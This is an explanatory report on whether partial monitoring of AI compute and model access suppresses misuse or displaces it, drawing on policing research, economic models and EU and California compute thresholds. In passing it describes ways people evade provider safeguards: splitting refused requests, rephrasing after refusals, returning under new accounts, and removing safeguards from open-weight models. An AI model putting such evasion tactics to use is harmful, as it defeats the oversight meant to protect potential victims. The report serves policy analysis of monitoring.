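# Does partial monitoring of AI compute and model access displace risky activity or suppress it?

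## What partial monitoring covers and how displacement is counted

Partial monitoring of AI means watching some of the ways people obtain computing power or capable AI models, but not others. For example, a company might close the account of someone who used its hosted AI model, which runs on the company's servers and answers over the internet, to write software for breaking into other people's computers. That person may then give up, open another account under a different name, move to a rival company's model, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's supervision. The company records one closed account in all four cases, but the misuse has stopped only if the person gave up.

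Suppression is a fall in total activity across watched and unwatched routes. Displacement is the movement of activity from a watched route to another route, place, time or method. A single measure can produce both at once. Evidence on the balance between them comes partly from records of AI chip exports, cloud customers and account bans, and partly from older settings such as policing and drug control.

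### Routes to compute and to models

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. An organization can get compute by buying chips to run in its own building, buying smuggled chips in breach of export controls, renting time on a cloud company's chips, or using a data center abroad, where other rules apply. Most people access models directly through a hosted service. Some go through a reseller, who holds an account with the developer and passes the access on, and others download an open-weight model.

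Some of these routes are much easier to watch than others. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is a particularly good place to intervene. Large training runs often need thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them. Regulators can quantify computing power, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because people can easily share them without giving up their own copies.

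The table lists the types of measures used to monitor each route. A know-your-customer check requires a provider to establish who a customer is, and sometimes who owns or controls the customer. A behavioral monitor checks the actions of a user or an AI agent for signs of misuse. Sastry and colleagues discuss the chip registry and workload monitoring, ideas that vary in readiness.

| Route | Measures that watch it | What those measures tend to miss |
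|---|---|---|
| Owned chips | Export licenses at the point of sale; a chip registry; reporting duties for large training runs | Use after the sale, unless the owner reports it |
| Smuggled chips | Customs checks and criminal investigations | Chips that have already arrived |
| Rented cloud | Know-your-customer checks; providers' reports of large training runs; workload monitoring | Small jobs, and customers who rent through someone else |
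| Overseas data centers | Export licenses for the chips; rules on remote access | Operators beyond the rule's reach |
| Hosted models | Identity checks, country blocks, behavioral monitors, bans | Users who look ordinary or come back under a new name |
| Resellers | The developer's monitors; contract terms | The person behind each request |
| Open-weight models | Duties on the developer before release | Nearly everything after the download |

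Some of the gaps are deliberate. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any control scheme, partly to protect privacy, but they also warn that narrow models with dangerous abilities may need little compute. The routes also overlap, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run on. A small model runs on a home computer, but the user of a very large one may have to go back to a cloud company that checks identities.

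A measure's coverage is the share of usable routes it monitors, weighted by how useful each route is. Suppose hosted models are twice as useful to a would-be attacker as the best open-weight model, and the attacker has no other route. Monitoring every hosted model then gives coverage of two thirds. If the open-weight model becomes as useful as the hosted models, coverage falls to one half, even though the monitoring hasn't changed.

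### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

The terms "displacement" and "diffusion of benefits" come from criminology. In *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) use the first for crime that relocates to other places and the second for reductions in crime elsewhere. They studied policing in particular areas, so they focused on geographic movement, but people who misuse AI can also move in other ways.

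Displacement by place is the simplest form, as when a company that cannot rent advanced chips in one country rents them in another. Displacement by time means acting before a control starts or after it lapses. A user might wait for a monitor to lapse, or a developer who expects a rule in January might finish a training run in December. Displacement by method means reaching the same end with a different technique, as when someone splits a request that a model would refuse into ten harmless-looking ones. Displacement by target means using the same technique on a different victim. For example, a fraudster whose English messages trip a provider's filter might write to other victims in a language that the filter handles badly.

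The actor can change too. For example, a provider bans a seller of phishing kits, which are ready-made tools for stealing passwords, and a competitor takes over the customers. Displacement by actor is easy to miss because a researcher who followed only the banned seller would see that the seller had stopped and record a success.

Diffusion of benefits is a fall in activity on routes that the measure did not cover. For example, a reseller who loses the accounts that brought in most of its money may close down, and so stop selling access to unmonitored models too. People who hear about bans at one company may also assume that every company watches as closely, and stop using services that are not monitored.

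### Counting the change in total activity

Let R be the amount of activity that a measure removes from the watched route. Let d be the displacement rate, the share of R that reappears elsewhere, and let S be the amount that disappears from unwatched routes through diffusion of benefits. Then:

change in total activity = −R + dR − S

Suppose a hosted service closes the accounts of 60 people, each of whom was running one scam. Of the 60, 24 carry on: 10 under new accounts, 8 with another provider and 6 on open-weight models. The displacement rate is 24/60, or 0.4. A person who returns to the same service under a new name counts as displaced, because the scam continues through an account the ban doesn't cover. Another 5 people, who had never used the service, hear about the bans and stop running one scam each. With R = 60, d = 0.4 and S = 5, the change is −60 + 24 − 5 = −41, or 41 fewer scams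 than there would have been without the bans.

The same expression rearranges to −(1 − d)R − S, which makes it easier to see how much displacement it takes for a measure to fail outright. At d = 0.9, total activity in the example still falls by 11. At d = 1, where everyone carries on, it still falls by 5 because of the people who stopped elsewhere. Total activity rises only if d exceeds 65/60, about 1.08. That could happen if the bans pushed people onto a cheaper or less restricted tool and they then did more than before. The sum gives every unit the same weight, although a scam or a training run may do more harm on one route than on another.

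Separating d from S is harder in practice than in the algebra. A survey of the unwatched routes in this example would show 19 more scams, because 24 moved there and 5 stopped. Dividing 19 by 60 gives 0.32, which understates the displacement rate. The total change is still correct, at −60 + 19 = −41, so such a survey can show whether activity fell overall even when it cannot distinguish those who moved from those who were deterred.

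A provider's published count of bans or refusals is, at best, a measure of R. Suppose two companies each report 60 bans. At the first, 6 of the banned users carry on elsewhere and 5 other people are deterred, so 59 fewer people engage in the risky activity. At the second, all 60 carry on elsewhere and nobody else is deterred, so the total is unchanged. Counts can also mislead about R. A person who returns twice and loses three accounts adds three to the count, so persistent evasion makes enforcement look more active. Refusal counts have a similar problem, because a user who rephrases a request and gets an answer on the fourth try has produced three refusals and no reduction in risky activity.

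Even a full count on every route would not show a measure's effect without a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had nobody introduced the measure. AI use is growing, so before-and-after comparisons are especially likely to mislead. Suppose the watched route carried 100 units of misuse last year and the unwatched routes 40, and that both would have grown by half on their own, to 150 and 60. With the effects worked out earlier, the watched route ends the year at 90 and the unwatched routes at 60 + 24 − 5 = 79. Total misuse is then 169 units, 41 fewer than the 210 that would have occurred without the measure. A before-and-after comparison would show a rise from 140 to 169, and a critic could conclude that the measure failed, or even that it pushed 39 units onto the unwatched routes. Researchers estimate the counterfactual by comparing similar people or places with and without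 the measure, ideally after assigning it at random.

### Training-compute thresholds in force in December 2026

A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which a developer or provider takes on legal duties. Laws usually state it as the total FLOP used in training, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The European Union and California have thresholds in force.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classified as having systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that this total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main training run. According to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching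 the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. It must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, protect the model against intrusion, and track and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and a provider can try to rebut the presumption.

The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is lower, at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the lighter duties that apply at this level, which are technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

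These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, changed Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, leaving the threshold and the systemic-risk duties as they were. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

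California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore brings duties under the EU's rules but not under SB 53. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

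Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of risks from their internal use of the models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

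New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that are not yet in effect. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same month, but its requirement for independent audits doesn't start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the first working compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order.

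Neither threshold bans anything by itself. A developer who files the documents and trains the model as planned has removed no activity from the watched route, so R is zero, but the law has produced information. *Training Compute Thresholds* and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* both defend thresholds on roughly these terms, as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, because training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

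A fixed compute threshold also covers less as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which algorithmic progress had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a developer could reach it without crossing California's threshold. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

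## What economic theory predicts when one route is watched

Researchers measure the displacement rate after a policy has taken effect, while economists try to predict it beforehand from the options open to each person. In the simplest model, each person can keep using the watched route, move to an unwatched one, or quit.

### Staying, moving and quitting

Suppose that an actor, who may be a person or a company, values success at v. On the watched route the actor gets v and pays a cost plus an expected penalty, which is the chance that the monitor catches the actor multiplied by what the actor then loses. The unwatched route has a relative quality q, so success there is worth only qv, and it costs c. An AI model that is worse at the task has a lower q. Money, time and the need for technical skill all add to c. The payoffs are:

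stay = v − (cost + expected penalty)

move = qv − c

quit = 0

Each actor takes the option with the highest payoff. If the penalty is heavy enough to rule out staying, actors with v above c/q move, and those with a lower v quit.

Now take 100 actors whose values, v, run evenly from 0 to 100. The watched route costs 10, so the 90 actors with v above 10 use it. A regulator then introduces monitoring with an expected penalty of 60, which raises the route's total cost to 70. Let q be 0.6 and c be 30. An actor with a v of 80 would gain 10 by staying and 0.6 × 80 − 30 = 18 by moving, so it moves. An actor with a v of 40 would lose 30 by staying and 6 by moving, so it quits. Actors move if their v is above 30/0.6 = 50, so 50 move and 40 quit.

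The table repeats the calculation for better and cheaper substitutes, with the same penalty each time.

| Unwatched route | Dividing line (c/q) | Move | Quit | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.6, c = 30 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0.56 |
| q = 0.9, c = 30 | 33 | 67 | 23 | 0.74 |
| q = 0.9, c = 15 | 17 | 83 | 7 | 0.93 |

A better substitute cuts the number who quit from 40 to 23, and halving its cost cuts that to 7. The same regulatory measure then suppresses about 7% of the activity, down from 44%.

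A heavier penalty would not help in any of these cases, because nobody is left on the watched route to face it. A lighter one might be preferable. With q at 0.6 and c at 30, a penalty of 40 brings the cost of the watched route to 50. The same 40 actors quit, but the other 50 stay on the watched route because staying is still worth more to them than moving. Raising the penalty to 60 moves all 50 to the unwatched substitute and makes nobody else quit. In general, raising the penalty suppresses activity until the watched route costs as much as c/q, and beyond that point it only displaces activity. For the best substitute in the table, that point comes at a penalty of about 7. To reduce activity further, a regulator has to make the substitute worse or more expensive.

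Motorcycle theft in Germany fits this reasoning. When the country began to enforce helmet-wearing, motorcycle thefts fell, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that neither substitute offered the thrill of a motorcycle, that bicycles were limited as transport, and that cars were generally harder to steal. In the terms used here, bicycles had a lower q than motorcycles, and cars had a lower q and a higher c.

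### When displaced acts do more harm, or less

So far, every act has counted as equally harmful. Let h be the harm done by the average displaced act, relative to the average act that the measure removed from the watched route. If the R removed acts did R units of harm, the displaced acts do d × h × R. Leaving aside any diffusion of benefits, total harm falls only if d × h is below 1. For the three substitutes in the table, total harm would rise if h exceeded 1.8, 1.35 and 1.08 respectively.

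Switching to a weaker AI model can bring h below 1. Someone who moves from the best hosted model to a weaker open-weight one may write less convincing scam messages or fail to get an attack working. If harm is proportional to quality, so that h equals q, then d × h is 0.33, 0.67 and 0.83 for the three substitutes, and total harm falls in each case. Running the strongest open-weight models also takes resources and expertise, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from those models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

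The lack of safeguards and supervision on downloaded models pushes h up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's, although many will lack the skill or the incentive. A hosted provider might refuse the worst step in a job or close the account after a week, but a job on a downloaded model can run for as long as the user likes. If each displaced act does twice the harm of the original, the first substitute in the table gives a d × h of 1.11, and total harm rises by 11% even though 40 of the 90 actors have quit. Displaced users can also weaken the watched route, because malicious actors may, according to the same report, study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

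A further problem is that the actors who quit are those who valued success least. With the first substitute, their average v is 30, compared with 75 for those who move. The quitters make up 44% of the actors, but if harm is proportional to v, they account for only 24% of the original harm, and h is about 1.36 even before counting any effect of the change of tool. Harm may not be proportional to v, since a person can care a great deal about a harmless prank. The assumption is more plausible for organized crime or for states, which spend heavily on the operations they value most.

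### Terrorism after airport screening

In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors to stop hijackers. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied the effects in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They analyzed several types of attack together to estimate how each changed when a policy began. Hijackings fell afterward, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased.

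These substitutes were good ones, with q close to 1. Other kinds of hostage-taking can bring ransoms, prisoner releases and wide media coverage, just as hijackings can, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes Enders's estimate as one-for-one substitution, or a d of about 1. Terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler. If both estimates are right, metal detectors increased the total harm.

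A later meta-analysis leaves the total effect less certain. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime-prevention research, the meta-analysis pooled five studies and found about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined change was not statistically significant and is compatible with either a modest fall or a modest rise in attacks. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are hardly independent. Time series also cannot rule out that kidnappings would have become more common in the 1970s anyway.

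Research on US embassies shows more clearly why counting incidents can mislead. Enders and Sandler found that fortifying the embassies led in the long run to fewer sieges but more assassinations. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but the human toll was greater. In that case, d was below 1 and d × h was above 1.

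Some spillovers in this research were beneficial. Enders and Sandler found that some types of attack are complements, meaning they rise and fall together, and that metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats.

### Why activity can fall on unwatched routes

The choice model so far cannot produce diffusion of benefits, because it assumes that every actor knows which route is watched and what using the alternative would require. Clarke and Weisburd explain diffusion by relaxing those assumptions. In what they call deterrence, offenders overestimate how far the monitoring reaches. In discouragement, offenders conclude that the crime now takes too much effort for the reward, even where the risk of arrest hasn't changed.

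Clarke and Weisburd's clearest example of deterrence is a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Staff had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the police had caught some vandals in well-publicized cases, but the children did not know how many buses had cameras. In parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20% after the phone company introduced a device that displayed the caller's number, although only 1 to 2% of customers had one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that after a university installed a camera over its parking lots, thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in a year, and fell just as much in the one lot outside the camera's view. These are small studies of single sites, and Clarke and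 Weisburd acknowledge that nobody had set out to measure diffusion in any of them.

The best evidence on what happens when offenders can't tell which targets are protected comes from car theft. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car, with no outward sign that it is there. The police switch it on remotely when the owner reports a theft. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities where Lojack was available and a smaller fall in the rest of the state. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary or robbery. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that every three Lojacks installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. The buyer of a Lojack received less than a tenth of the benefit,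 and almost all of the rest went to other car owners.

In the choice model, hiding the device removes the unwatched route. A thief who can't tell which cars carry a transmitter faces the same expected penalty on every car, so switching cars doesn't lower his risk. Airport screening left an unwatched route, because any terrorist could see that airports had metal detectors and that diplomats' homes did not.

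Mexico provides a more direct comparison, because thieves there could identify which cars had the same device. From 2001, Ford fitted Lojack to certain new models in four states and advertised which ones had it. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' theft records to estimate that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same Ford models rose by 22 a year, equivalent to about 18% of the thefts prevented. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, probably because many thieves were supplying a market for parts that fitted only those Fords. Letting thieves identify the protected cars therefore turned a benefit for other car owners into a harm, but most of the prevented thefts were not displaced. The data cover only insured vehicles, and the estimate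 depends on projecting earlier theft trends correctly.

Monitoring of AI use has features of both cases. Users of a hosted service usually can't tell which conversations the provider examines, or how closely other providers monitor theirs. Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer knows that no provider can see the prompts. Uncertainty can therefore extend deterrence from one hosted service to others, but it gives users little reason to avoid open-weight models.

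Keeping people unsure of where they are watched deters them only if there is enough monitoring. Lazear (2004) illustrates this with speeding in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*. Suppose that speeding is worth 20 to a driver and the fine is 100. If the police watch 30% of roads without revealing which ones, the expected fine is 30 and the driver obeys the limit everywhere. If they watch only 10%, the expected fine is 10 and the driver speeds everywhere. The police then do better to announce the locations, since drivers will at least slow down there. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that random bursts of intense monitoring can also be part of the best strategy for minimizing crime. In the speeding example, patrols that cover 10% of all roads could instead cover 30% of the roads in a third of the districts, which is enough to stop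 speeding there if drivers know that a crackdown is on.

An AI user who can replace a closed account for a few dollars loses little from a ban, so the provider would have to catch a large share of misuse before uncertainty about being caught deterred that user. Deterrence can also wear off. Clarke and Weisburd cite drunk-driving crackdowns that lost their effect once drivers learned that they were less likely to be caught than they had thought.

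### Shared suppliers and wasted effort

Activity on an unwatched route can also fall when both routes depend on the same business. Many car thieves sell to chop shops, which break stolen cars up for parts. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) models a shop in which every stolen car brings a separate chance that the police discover the operation. If that chance is 1% per car, a shop that handles 50 cars a year has about a 39% chance of discovery, and one that handles 100 has a 63% chance. A shop that closes no longer buys any stolen cars, whether or not they carry a Lojack transmitter. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led the police to 53 chop shops, according to NBER.

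The AI equivalent of a chop shop might be a reseller who serves hundreds of customers through a few accounts, where one customer's conduct can expose all the rest. Chips are a more basic shared input. Developers can make an AI system more capable by using more compute in training or at inference, when the finished model answers requests. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or make many attempts. The second version falls below both the EU's threshold and California's. Ansari argues that a rule applied to only one stage works as well as the same rule applied to the other only if most of the regulated activity happens at that stage and developers have little scope to swap one kind of compute for the other. Both stages run on chips, so a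 measure that covers chips is harder to avoid by switching between them, but it does not help with a model small enough to run on hardware that no measure covers.

Watching some routes can discourage people by making unwatched ones harder to find, even without uncertainty about arrest or a common supplier. On one British housing estate, burglars broke into homes to empty coin-operated gas and electricity meters. A project removed the coin meters only from homes that had already been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell across the whole estate. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash in a house chosen at random, so searching was no longer worth the trouble. Similarly, a fraudster who finds that three of the five best-known AI services demand identity documents might give up without trying the other two. In the choice model, this raises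 c, because the cost of an unwatched route includes searching for it.

### Does regulation only move harm?

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI regulation based on categories of risk "often displaces rather than eliminates harm". On this view, companies, users and regulators adapt to one another. A company under a new rule can move a function to another country, pass the risk to its customers, or replace a regulated practice with a similar one that attracts less attention. Its compliance record then improves, but the harm continues where it is harder to see.

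Paz illustrates this with an imagined law on discrimination in automated hiring and lending. A company splits the work of one high-risk system among a filter, a recommendation tool and a human reviewer who mostly follows the recommendations. Each part falls below the legal threshold. Auditors check the parts separately and miss the discrimination that comes from combining them.

In the choice model, displacement is complete only if all 90 of the original actors find the substitute worthwhile, which requires c/q to be no higher than 10. With a q of 0.9, the unwatched route could cost at most 9, slightly less than the watched route cost before monitoring began. Complete displacement also requires that there be no diffusion of benefits and that demand for the activity be more or less fixed, so that a rule changes how people pursue it but not how many do. Clarke and Weisburd found the same assumption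 of fixed demand in older criminology, which treated the volume of crime as a product of offenders' motives and gave opportunity a minor role. They blame this assumption for the belief that displacement is inevitable.

The hiring example comes close to meeting these conditions. The divided system makes much the same decisions as the old one, so q is near 1, and reorganizing some software may cost less than complying with the law. But smaller companies in the scenario also leave the market or avoid the regulated fields, and some of that is suppression, even if it leaves the large companies with more power. The example is an illustration without data. A developer who loses access to a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips faces a much higher c than a company reorganizing its software, so there is no reason to expect the same displacement rate for both.

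*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a more conditional version of the claim, arguing that limits on access to AI models may displace risk when they come "without governed alternatives". One such alternative would be a monitored cloud service with subsidized prices. Suppose 30 of the 50 actors who moved to the first substitute in the table had purposes that a regulator would permit. If a monitored service gave them full quality at a cost of 10, all 30 would prefer it, and only 20 actors would move somewhere unmonitored. Gomes accepts that people who set out to evade oversight would still leave, and they are the ones a regulator has most reason to worry about.

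Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders as evidence that demand migrates. In the survey, 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This indicates that some employees get around workplace bans, but it can't be used to calculate a displacement rate because the survey did not count the employees who obeyed.

Paz accounts for change over time better than the choice model does, since the calculations above hold q and c fixed. Hijackings picked up again between 1978 and 1981, after terrorists had found ways around the metal detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler mention plastic guns and bottles of liquid that hijackers said were flammable. Displaced customers also give suppliers a reason to improve the unwatched route. If the 50 actors who move in the first year attract resellers who raise q from 0.6 to 0.9 and cut c from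 30 to 15, then 33 of the 40 who quit will come back. A researcher who measured displacement in the first year would report a rate of 0.56 and miss its rise to 0.93. By contrast, enforcement against suppliers, such as the raids on chop shops, makes the substitute harder to find and more expensive to use.

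## Field trials of policing at crime hot spots

Policing trials provide the best causal evidence on displacement because researchers can decide at random which places the police watch. Crime clusters in small places called hot spots, often a single block or street corner. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reports that these places generate about half of all criminal events. A city can send extra patrols to some hot spots, leave the rest with ordinary policing, and count the crimes in the streets around both groups. Because the assignment is random, if crime differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the extra patrols probably caused the difference.

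### The weighted displacement quotient

In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a standard way to compare what happens next to a police operation with what happens inside it. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, set out the method. An analyst counts crimes in a target area (A), in a buffer area where displaced crime is most likely to go (B), and in a control area that reflects the general trend (C). With 0 for the period before the operation and 1 for the period during it, the weighted displacement quotient is:

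WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The numerator is the change in crime in the buffer relative to the control area, and the denominator is the change in crime in the target area relative to the control area. Suppose crime in the control area rises by 10%.

| Area | Before | During, with displacement | During, with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | 77 | 77 |
| Buffer | 200 | 231 | 209 |
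| Control | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

In both cases the target's ratio falls from 0.10 to 0.07, a change of −0.03. With displacement, the buffer's ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so the quotient is 0.01/−0.03, or −0.33. If crime had followed the control area's trend, the target would have had 110 crimes and the buffer 220, so the police prevented 33 crimes in the target and 11 reappeared nearby. With diffusion, the buffer's ratio falls to 0.19, so the quotient is +0.33. The buffer still had more crimes than before, but 11 fewer than if it had followed that trend.

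A quotient below −1 means the buffer gained more crime than the target lost. If all the displaced and deterred crime falls inside the buffer, the quotient equals S/R − d in the notation used earlier. It is therefore a net figure and cannot separate displacement from diffusion when both occur.

The quotient can be misleading when an operation has little effect on its target. In the winter of 2004–05, police in Camden, New Jersey, ran seven weeks of high-visibility patrols. Violent crime rose by 7.7% in the target area and by 6.6% in the rest of the city, so the quotient's denominator was close to zero. Violent crime fell by 54% in the buffer. The quotient was −108.5, which normally indicates severe displacement, although violent crime in the target and buffer together had fallen by a third. Bowers and Johnson advised against interpreting the quotient when the target has not improved. The quotient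 also has no confidence interval, so Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, replaced it with a difference that does have one.

### Reviews of the trials

Bowers and colleagues found 44 eligible studies of geographically focused policing and pooled the 16 that had enough data. Crime fell significantly in the target areas. In the surrounding areas, the average change was toward diffusion of benefits (less crime), but it was not statistically significant.

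Braga and colleagues reviewed a larger group of 65 studies, 27 of them randomized, which contained 78 tests of hot spots policing. The studies reported notable reductions in crime or disorder in 62 of those tests. The average effect size was 0.132 overall, 0.109 in the randomized trials and 0.171 in the quasi-experiments, where researchers compare places they did not assign at random. These effect sizes are standardized differences, which the reviewers mostly derived from odds ratios. Converting 0.109 back to an odds ratio gives roughly 18% less crime than at the control sites.

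The reviewers pooled 40 tests of surrounding areas and found an average effect of 0.086 in the direction of diffusion, or roughly 14% less crime. Diffusion outweighed displacement in 29 tests, and the reverse was true in 11. A 14% fall would be very large, because a surrounding area often has more total crime than the hot spot itself. Weaker study designs may explain much of the average. The largest significant diffusion effects all came from quasi-experiments, while the only significant displacement effect came from a randomized trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia. Studies in journals also reported much larger effects on the targeted places (0.200) than reports, theses and other work outside journals (0.060), which suggests some publication bias.

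Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014) looked at larger areas in *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits in Large-Scale Geographic Areas*. They found 43 quasi-experiments, pooled 20 of them, and also concluded that displacement was uncommon. Evaluators of a British neighborhood renewal program examined 383 buffer zones and, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, saw diffusion of benefits in 23%, displacement in 2% and neither in 75%.

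Most of these studies were too small to show whether policing displaced crime. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) point out that the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. They argue that even the pooled evidence is compatible with large harmful spillovers.

### Jersey City

Researchers usually design a trial to measure the effect on the targeted area and look for displacement afterward. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) designed the experiment in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* to measure displacement. They chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one with street prostitution and one with drug dealing and violence. They favored crimes committed for money because they assumed these offenders would feel pressure to continue elsewhere. They also wanted the surrounding streets to have enough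 crime that a drop would be visible, but not so much that it would hide any crime that moved in.

The police then worked both sites far more intensively than a normal patrol would. At the drug site, nine narcotics officers covered an area that previously had two, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders and tried to keep them in jail before trial. At the prostitution site, two officers patrolled full time, undercover officers arrested clients in seven stings, and community groups offered the women social services and drug treatment. The researchers drew two rings of streets around each site, and these were to get no extra policing. Officers carried maps of the boundary and had to justify any arrest outside it.

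Trained observers made more than 6,100 observations of single blocks, each lasting 20 minutes. In the first month, visible prostitution fell by almost 70% in one target area, and visible drug activity fell by 55% in the other. Neither moved into the surrounding streets. After adjustment for citywide trends, prostitution in those streets fell by 38 to 64%, depending on the ring and the period. Drug activity there fell by 33 to 80%, but there had been so little of it to begin with that the declines were not significant at the 5% level.

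The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom the police had arrested in the target areas. Only three of the prostitutes (9.7%) and six of the people from the drug site (11.8%) had moved their activity elsewhere. Most lived near where they worked and relied on people they knew there. Dealers expected violence if they moved into an established market. One said, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf." Offenders were also unsure where the crackdown ended and how long it would last, which may explain why some held back in streets the police were not targeting.

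These results have several weaknesses. There were only two sites and neither had a comparison site, so the adjustment for citywide trends depends on emergency calls. The observers counted only what was visible from the street, so they would have recorded a fall in crime when some prostitutes began arranging appointments with clients to stay off it. The interviews may also understate movement, because people who had left the target area for good were unlikely to be arrested there and interviewed. Finally, crime in the surrounding streets probably fell partly because police locked up people who had been active in both places, which suppresses crime without offenders deciding to quit.

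### Bogotá

The largest trial suggests the opposite. In 2016 Bogotá picked 1,919 troubled streets, each the stretch between two intersections, and randomly selected 756 of them for eight months of extra patrols. Without adding officers, the city raised police time on each of those streets from 92 minutes a day to about 169. It also randomly selected 201 of the 1,919 for better lighting and clean-up, so some streets got both treatments. Blattman and colleagues had police records for all 136,984 streets in the city, which let them compare untreated streets close to a treated one with untreated streets farther away.

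The two measures prevented an estimated 100 or so crimes on the treated streets. Including changes within 250 meters, the best estimate was a citywide increase of about 800 reported crimes, or 2%. The 90% confidence interval included zero, so this is weak evidence that the program increased crime. The results are better evidence against a large benefit, because the 2019 analysis ruled out a total fall of more than 2 to 3%. The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), put the limit at 2%.

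If 100 crimes were prevented and some 900 extra occurred nearby, the displacement rate would be 9, which is hard to believe. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) gives the Bogotá estimate of displaced crimes as about 872. Spread over the roughly 78,000 streets within 250 meters, that is one extra crime per 89 streets in eight months. Such a high rate can arise because the city is so large that a tiny error in the effect per street changes the citywide total by hundreds of crimes.

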